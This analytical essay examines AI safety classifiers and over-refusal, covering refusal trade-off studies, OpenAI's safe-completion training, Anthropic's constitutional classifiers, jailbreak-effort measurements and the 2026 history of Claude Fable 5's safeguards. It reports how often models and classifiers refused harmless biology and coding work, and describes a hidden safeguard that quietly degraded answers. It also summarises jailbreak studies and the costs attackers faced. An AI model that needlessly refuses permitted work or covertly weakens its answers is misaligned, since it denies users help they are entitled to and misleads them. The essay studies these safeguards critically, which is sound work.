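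Most of these tests cover the model without its classifiers, so they can miss many of the blocks users encounter. Anthropic measured very low over-refusal in Claude Fable 5 itself, but the classifiers around it blocked many harmless biology questions.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B rarely refused harmless prompts but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B declined to help with a website because it would feature debatable content. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. The models also differ in quality, and a good one can do better on both measures, so making any one model more cautious may still cause more needless refusals.

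Another approach is to run a classifier on live traffic and count the requests it blocks or would have blocked. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so the share blocked is close to the over-refusal rate, and nobody has to judge each request. This gives a much better estimate of how often ordinary users are blocked than a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse, so their behaviour depended heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about igniting fireworks but refused another that asked for the same details.

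Safe-completion training, the alternative OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on how harmful the model's answer is. The model first learns from examples that follow a written policy and take one of three forms: a full answer, general guidance without usable details, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. It then answers further prompts, and two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and the other for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is *h* × *s*, so an answer must score well on both to earn a high reward.

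Suppose a borderline question has three possible answers. A full answer is very helpful (1.0) but unsafe (0.2), so its reward is 0.2. A flat refusal is safe (1.0) but nearly useless (0.1), so its reward is 0.1. General guidance is safe (1.0) and fairly helpful (0.6), so its reward is 0.6, and training makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user seemed to want instructions, but it now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars. It should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

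Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects, and another model graded the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and made little difference to safety otherwise. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by nine percentage points when the purpose was unclear and ten when it was malicious. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so this improvement can't be attributed entirely to the training method.

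Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

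People with harmless requests gained less than the overall figures suggest. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless prompts but by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. A flat refusal scored 1 on that scale, safety advice scored 2, and a useful alternative could score 3, so the higher scores for malicious prompts often reflected more constructive refusals. The model in this comparison also gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour slightly more often, although Yuan and colleagues think these answers were probably less harmful.

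In the fireworks example, GPT-5 listed the details it would not provide, referred the user to safety standards and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers. This avoids a drawback of the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, which did not indicate that anything was missing. A licensed technician who needs the missing numbers still has to get them elsewhere, and may have a reason to look for a jailbreak.

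### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers begin with a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content is harmful or acceptable. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, a language model uses the rules to generate many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

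In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused 0.38% of live traffic and added about 23% to the cost of running the model.

People who keep trying are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. In a study of an early version of the classifiers, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on most questions in a subject. None found one that gave about as much detail as an unguarded model. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an average of 50 hours, and each needed at least 33.

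The successful answers usually contained less detail than those of an unguarded model. Anthropic scored both against a checklist for each question, and the jailbroken answers earned about 70% as many points overall, though they did slightly better than the unguarded model on one of the eight questions. Participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed publicly were smaller than the ones in the challenge and were designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

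*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. It judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. A simple formula called a linear probe first estimates whether the exchange is harmful. The probe adds very little computation because it uses calculations the model already performs as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system decides from a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of live use, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

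Paid testers attacked four versions. In the table below, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological or similar weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | Live traffic refused | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 type) | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
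| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final version needs far less computation than the 2025-type system. If that system still added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, the final version would add less than 1%. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Anthropic's later version of the old design had already achieved most of that fall, with a rate of 0.073%. Two of the newer systems also refused less than the final one.

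It's also uncertain how much harder the final system is to jailbreak. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. But if it had been as weak as the 2025 type, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The rounds also differed in their questions and rewards. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

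A system can have a low overall refusal rate and still refuse particular users often. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If one request in 200 concerned laboratory biology and nearly all the blocks fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that about one in ten of biologists' requests was blocked.

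### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. The following numbers are invented. One request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. In 10 million requests:

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 5,000 |

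The classifier is correct in 95 of about 5,095 blocks, or roughly 2%. It blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. This is still worthwhile if missing a harmful request is more than about 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, as it surely is when the request is for serious help with a biological weapon.

The share of correct blocks depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct. If the rate stayed at one in 100,000, the developer would have to reduce needless blocks to about one in 105,000 harmless requests for half the blocks to be correct.

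A single block is therefore poor evidence against a user. Repeated blocks would be much stronger evidence if the classifier's errors were independent. In that case, if one user in 100,000 is malicious and sends only harmful requests, someone whose first two requests are both blocked is about 97% likely to be malicious. But a real classifier's errors are not independent. A virologist may send 20 similar questions about the same harmless experiment, and a classifier that misjudges the first will probably misjudge the rest. A developer who suspends accounts after a fixed number of blocks could end up suspending mainly specialists.

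Heavy users also have more requests blocked. If 0.05% of ordinary requests are blocked, someone who sends 50 a day will have one blocked about every 40 days, while someone who sends two a day will go almost three years between blocks. Among owners of 1974 cars, those who drove the most were also the most likely to have a defeated seat-belt interlock.

### Staged classifiers and voting sensors

In a chemical plant, requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown greatly reduces nuisance trips but raises the chance of missing a danger. A staged classifier makes a similar trade-off, because the second stage examines only what the first sends it. Anthropic limits misses by setting the first stage to send on far more than the system eventually blocks.

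Using two classifiers reduces needless blocks less than using two independent sensors would. In the two-stage version, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second, which Anthropic had set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats when used alone. If their errors were independent, the system would have blocked about 0.01% of traffic, but it blocked 0.036%. The comparison is rough because the chats differed from live traffic and some of the blocks were presumably correct. Still, the two classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same chats, such as harmless questions about a toxin.

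Combining different kinds of classifier seems to help, as it does with sensors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used for the test, which probably inflates the result a little.

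All these classifiers still depend on the same rules and much the same training data. If the rules omit a danger, the probe and the classifier may both miss it, like two pressure sensors connected to the same blocked pipe. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, but has not published how often the refusals and the classifiers fail together.

The comparison with sensors is also less favourable because sensors fail by chance, while a jailbreaker looks for a request that every safeguard will miss. Suppose two safeguards can each block a request, and each misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in 400 gets past both, and someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If a twentieth of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness common to both, about twice as many attacks get through.

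Stopping people from making 1,000 attempts may therefore be more useful than adding a third similar classifier. Finding shared weaknesses early, as a plant does by testing its sensors, may be too. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the company offers outside testers up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and can often correct a weakness within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers.

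### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025) probably describes the same change in *State of Jailbreaks* when he says that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

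Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, attributes such gains to work on safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Protection was also uneven, since attackers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The models and subjects may have differed from those behind the earlier seven-hour figure, so the shorter time isn't evidence that safeguards had weakened. It also isn't comparable with the 33 hours or more that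 members of the public needed in Anthropic's challenge, because Davies's team are government specialists.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares several companies' models under the same conditions. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

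Those figures are for an attacker with little expertise, and a skilled one could probably find more. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who fails with one model can try another, so strong safeguards at two companies do much less good while comparable models elsewhere are easy to jailbreak.

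GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Without its classifiers, it refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for the older model. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the difference, but half came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself did find some that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and it added protections against them.

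Figures from outside testers may become harder to get for the newest models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

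## Claude Fable 5: six months of widening and narrowing the blocks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests. Soon afterward, a jailbreak report led the American government to restrict the model, and Anthropic had to widen some of the blocks. It narrowed them again in August and September.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on users |
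|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, and almost all biology blocked |
| 11 June | Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard with a visible one | AI developers could see when it affected them |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | Nobody could use the model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocks on harmless coding |
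| 7 August | Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per coding session |
| 9 November | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 | Strong safeguards remained in both fields |

### The launch

Anthropic launched the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers passed certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

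The biology block was especially broad. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. It worried that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research, and the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. This skill could help researchers develop gene therapies, which use such viruses to carry genes into cells, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

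Anthropic could have waited for a more precise classifier, which it later estimated would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Instead, most users got the model at once, and people with biology questions bore much of the burden of the less precise classifier.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Opus 4.8 was still available, so the practical alternative to a model that fell back to it 5% of the time was using it all the time. This is a good answer to users who felt worse off than before the launch, but a weaker one to people who think Anthropic should have started work on a precise biology classifier earlier.

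Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had announced a month earlier that he was joining Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic itself wrote that they were stricter than ideal.

The classifiers were hard to defeat. Outside testers in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI, the British institute, made progress towards one in a brief test. Another tester sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them.

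### What 5% of sessions means

A session can contain many requests, so the share of sessions with a block is much higher than the share of requests blocked. If the classifiers block one request in 400, or 0.25%, the chance that all the requests in a 20-request session get through is 0.9975^20, or about 95.1%. About 4.9% of these sessions would contain at least one block. The blogger cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the session rate can mislead people who run coding agents for long periods. At the same rate per request, about 39% of sessions with 200 requests would contain a block.

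A block can also affect later requests because, according to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays with Opus after a fallback until the user switches back. If nobody in the 20-request example switched back, Opus would answer about 2.6% of all requests, ten times the share the classifiers blocked. A user who switches back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation.

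The example assumes that every request is equally likely to be blocked, which was far from true in June. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, while only 1% of the other 960 did, the overall rate would still be about 5%. Biologists would be blocked in every session, while most other people would rarely be blocked at all.

Outside tests showed a similar imbalance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Vals AI, a firm that tests models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score fell to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked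 at least that share of the test.

The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult test, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still got the highest score recorded at the time.

The 55.56% figure overstates the loss for someone using the Claude app, because Opus answers instead and usually gets such questions right. The figure is more realistic for a company that connects its own software to Fable 5, where fallback is off until the company sets it up. But exam questions that Opus can answer are weak evidence about long research tasks, where the gap between the two models is wider.

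A fairer way to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance is to compare Fable with Mythos, since they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the September version of Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. The safeguards seem to have lowered Fable's score by about five points, though part of the difference may be chance.

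### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for some work on developing advanced AI models. Instead of passing requests to Opus, it made Fable 5's own answers less useful, and users could not tell when this happened. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic hid the safeguard because a visible one is easier to probe. Someone who sees every block can keep changing a request until it gets through, and learn which wordings to avoid. If the only sign is a slightly worse answer, that person has to work out whether each attempt succeeded. For AI training code, this could mean running an expensive experiment every time.

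But a researcher with a legitimate project has the same difficulty. If an experiment fails, they can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the model's advice was deliberately poor. They also have no reason to try a different model or report a mistake, so Anthropic would hear about fewer needless interventions. One researcher complained to Silicon Canals that this was an underhand way to lose access to the best models. Although the safeguard affected only about three requests in 10,000, anyone in the field who got a bad answer might now suspect that the safeguard was responsible.

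Chemical plants display bypasses in the control room for a similar reason. People who can't see a safeguard's state are likely to misdiagnose what happens next, as the operators upstairs at Illiopolis probably did.

Anthropic gave up the hidden version within two days. A change log dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that the company had rewritten its description of the safeguard. According to the new description, such requests trigger a fallback to an Opus model, as requests in the other restricted fields do. The help page now lists the affected kinds of work, including infrastructure for training a model across many computers and AI chip design.

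Anthropic has since made probing more expensive without hiding the result. It charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model answers, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), a 2,000-token request costs two cents, so 10,000 attempts would cost $200. That would hardly trouble a well-funded attacker, but the charge doesn't mislead honest users. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks, because it charges only in the categories with the fewest false alarms.

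### The jailbreak report and the export controls

On Friday 12 June, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* links the order to warnings that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak.

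Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8 and models from two other companies found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reports that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards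 and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the classifier as an answer to the government's concerns. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

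The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, much as a coded door switch stops people from using a spare key but prevents few other workarounds. Programmers who had never heard of the jailbreak ran into the extra blocks in their ordinary work.

Political pressure ended the seat-belt interlock, but it pushed Anthropic towards more blocking. The government could take the whole product off the market for failing to block one request, while users whose requests were needlessly blocked could only complain or leave. A single missed request could therefore lose the company 19 days of business, even if the request was harmless. A developer that expects this has a commercial reason to block more than safety alone would justify.

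### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one for cybersecurity, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates each jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) The rating depends on four scores:

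| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

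The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. The scorer may raise the final level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. One that does so today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability.

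By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in the report. Yet it led to a shutdown and a broader classifier. An agreed scale might have helped Anthropic persuade the government that the jailbreak was minor. It could also give developers a reason to leave minor jailbreaks alone instead of blocking more harmless work whenever someone reports one.

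Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against existing tools can understate what it gives attackers. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month, and similar jailbreaks work on all of them. Each company can point out that attackers could get the same help from the other two models, so each jailbreak gets a low score, even though the three models together have given attackers something new. To avoid this, scorers would have to compare each model with what was available before any of the three came out.

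Adding the scores is also a rough method. A jailbreak that helps attackers only a little but is broad, easy and public may get the same total as one that gives an expert a major advantage but is narrow and hard to find. Scorers are free to raise a level, which helps if they are willing to do it, but a developer scoring jailbreaks of its own model has some reason not to.

### Narrowing the biology blocks

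Anthropic narrowed the biology blocks first. After the August update, Fable 5 could help with many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how to make sense of a biology course topic, and doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

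These subjects are difficult because beneficial and harmful work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A request to isolate those components, on its own, gives a classifier little evidence of whether the work is beneficial or harmful.

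The 85% reduction suggests that most of the biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. If people kept asking the same questions, Fable 5 would have answered in August about 85 of every 100 that fell back in June.

However, Anthropic has described the reduction in two ways. In August it said that all biology fallbacks combined had fallen by about 85%. In September it said that the classifier fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first figure would include any harmful requests that the new classifier wrongly let through.

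Anthropic also made the remaining fallbacks less of a loss for users by passing biology requests to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8. This should also weaken the incentive to bypass the classifier, because someone who gets a nearly equivalent answer from the second model has less to gain from a jailbreak than someone who gets no answer.

### Narrowing the cybersecurity blocks

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The first is prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The second is high-risk work that can be legitimate, such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems with permission. Anthropic blocks this too. The third is low-risk work, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. When Fable 5 returned in July, its classifiers still blocked a large fraction of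 this work as a safety margin. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging and installing security updates, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but continued to block the same work on compiled programs, which computers run. This is a sensible dividing line because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. However, it also stops some defenders who need to check software they bought.

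Some of the 60% reduction in blocks therefore comes from a change in what Anthropic permits. The classifier also seems to have become more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that, in a test on purely defensive coding, the new version blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but still more than Opus 5.

The 60% cut is also relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", probably the version that Anthropic had widened in July. If, for example, there were 100 needless blocks a day in June and the July classifier raised this to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60 a day, only 40% fewer than at launch.

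Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1 still blocks fewer requests than Fable 5, because the margin is measured from the line between what Anthropic allows and what it wants to stop, and that line had moved to allow more. Suppose every request has a danger score from 0 to 100. If Fable 5 was meant to stop everything above 60 and had a margin of 20, it blocked everything above 40. If Fable 5.1 is meant to stop everything above 75 and has a margin of 25, it blocks everything above 50.

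Anthropic has also kept some of the safeguards in later releases. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable 5.2 and says the company has expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

The new overall fallback rate is hard to calculate from these reductions because it depends on how the original fallbacks were divided between subjects. If biology and cybersecurity each caused fallbacks in 2% of sessions in June, and everything else in 1%, cuts of 85% and 60% would bring the total from 5% to about 2.1%. This estimate leaves out the extra blocks in July and assumes the reduction for coding sessions applied everywhere.

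### Whether Fable 5.1 became easier to jailbreak

The tests before the September release found little sign that narrower blocks had made the model easier to misuse. In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The attacker had up to 400 attempts at each task and learned when the safeguards had blocked it.

The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the new version, Fable 5.1, and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers ended up with a working exploit in four sessions, but only by using a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could have a harmful or harmless purpose. It got useful information on two, both from the second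 group.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic judged them by its new rules. When testers got Fable 5.1 to find and fix a vulnerability, for example, Anthropic no longer counted that as a failure. This is reasonable if the rules are right, but if allowing vulnerability discovery helps attackers more than Anthropic expects, these tests can't reveal the mistake.

### Evidence from real users

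The tests also can't show whether needless blocks led more people to attempt jailbreaks, or whether narrower blocks let more harm through. Anthropic's announcements in August and September report how many blocks the changes removed, but they don't compare the number of jailbreak attempts or the amount of misuse before and after.

Some evidence suggests that the blocks encouraged people to leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models says users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This is one person's impression, and price was another common complaint about Fable 5. The explanation is plausible, though, because a programmer can often switch to another company's model in a few minutes, while a machine operator usually has to use the lathe the factory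 owns.

The best evidence about misuse comes from a tool that Anthropic calls self-assessment. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to judge whether the conversation was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) compared these judgements on Fable 5 with those of a stronger classifier. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

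A 1% false-alarm rate would be very high for a classifier that blocks requests, but self-assessment only marks conversations for review. Its mistakes take up Anthropic's time without interrupting users, so people with harmless requests have little reason to look for a workaround. The disadvantage is that the model has already answered by the time anyone reviews the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This period includes both the broadest blocks and the narrower ones that followed, so the finding doesn't show that narrowing the blocks was responsible. Monthly case counts alone would not settle the question, because a better detector finds more misuse even when the amount of misuse stays the same.

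A before-and-after comparison of jailbreak attempts would have similar problems. Many people test a new model out of curiosity in its first weeks, so attempts would probably have fallen by August even if Anthropic had changed nothing. The 19-day suspension also interrupted whatever trend there was.

Anthropic's staggered release of the August update may allow a better comparison. It changed the biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August, and planned to update the versions offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds afterwards. For a time, some customers should have had the narrower blocks while others still had the broad ones. If needless blocks lead to jailbreaking, jailbreak attempts should have fallen faster in the first group. If the narrower classifier let more harm through, misuse should have risen faster in that group.

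Comparing each group of customers with its own record from July would account for many of the lasting differences between the two groups. Anthropic would also need to count attempts the same way for both groups, without relying on the classifier it was changing. A broad classifier flags more requests of every kind, so narrowing it would immediately reduce the suspicious activity it recorded, even if no user had changed their behaviour. Self-assessment might provide a more consistent count, as long as Anthropic used the same version for both groups throughout.

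## Verified access: looser safeguards for checked users

After the August update, Anthropic still intended Fable 5's classifier to block virology questions, because a question alone doesn't show whether the user is developing a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run verified-access programmes, which loosen safeguards for users whose identity, institution and purpose the company has checked.

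Such a check is useful because requests from users who pass it are less likely to be harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer blocks any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and that 1 in 1,000 virology requests from the public is harmful. The developer will block them all. If vetting turns away 99% of malicious applicants and admits 90% of legitimate ones, only about 1 in 90,000 requests from the admitted group is harmful, and the developer can answer them. But if 1 in 5,000 of the group's requests came from thieves using stolen accounts, the developer would have to block them all again. The developer therefore has to know who is using an account after approval as well as before.

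### Anthropic's programme for security work

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered security specialists one level of looser access, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models. Its current guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers, all including Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
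| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Organisations that test critical infrastructure |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing systems such as power grids and flight software |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

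An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and for Red Team Access it also has to show that it does this work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. In-house testers have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the American government review applications for Specialized Access together.

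Every tier still blocks some requests, including those for help with extortion or mass destruction of data, and any whose author states a malicious purpose. The biology safeguards don't change either. Approved users can still be blocked needlessly, and Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting this in a September letter to one applicant. By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data, and people review what its automated systems flag.

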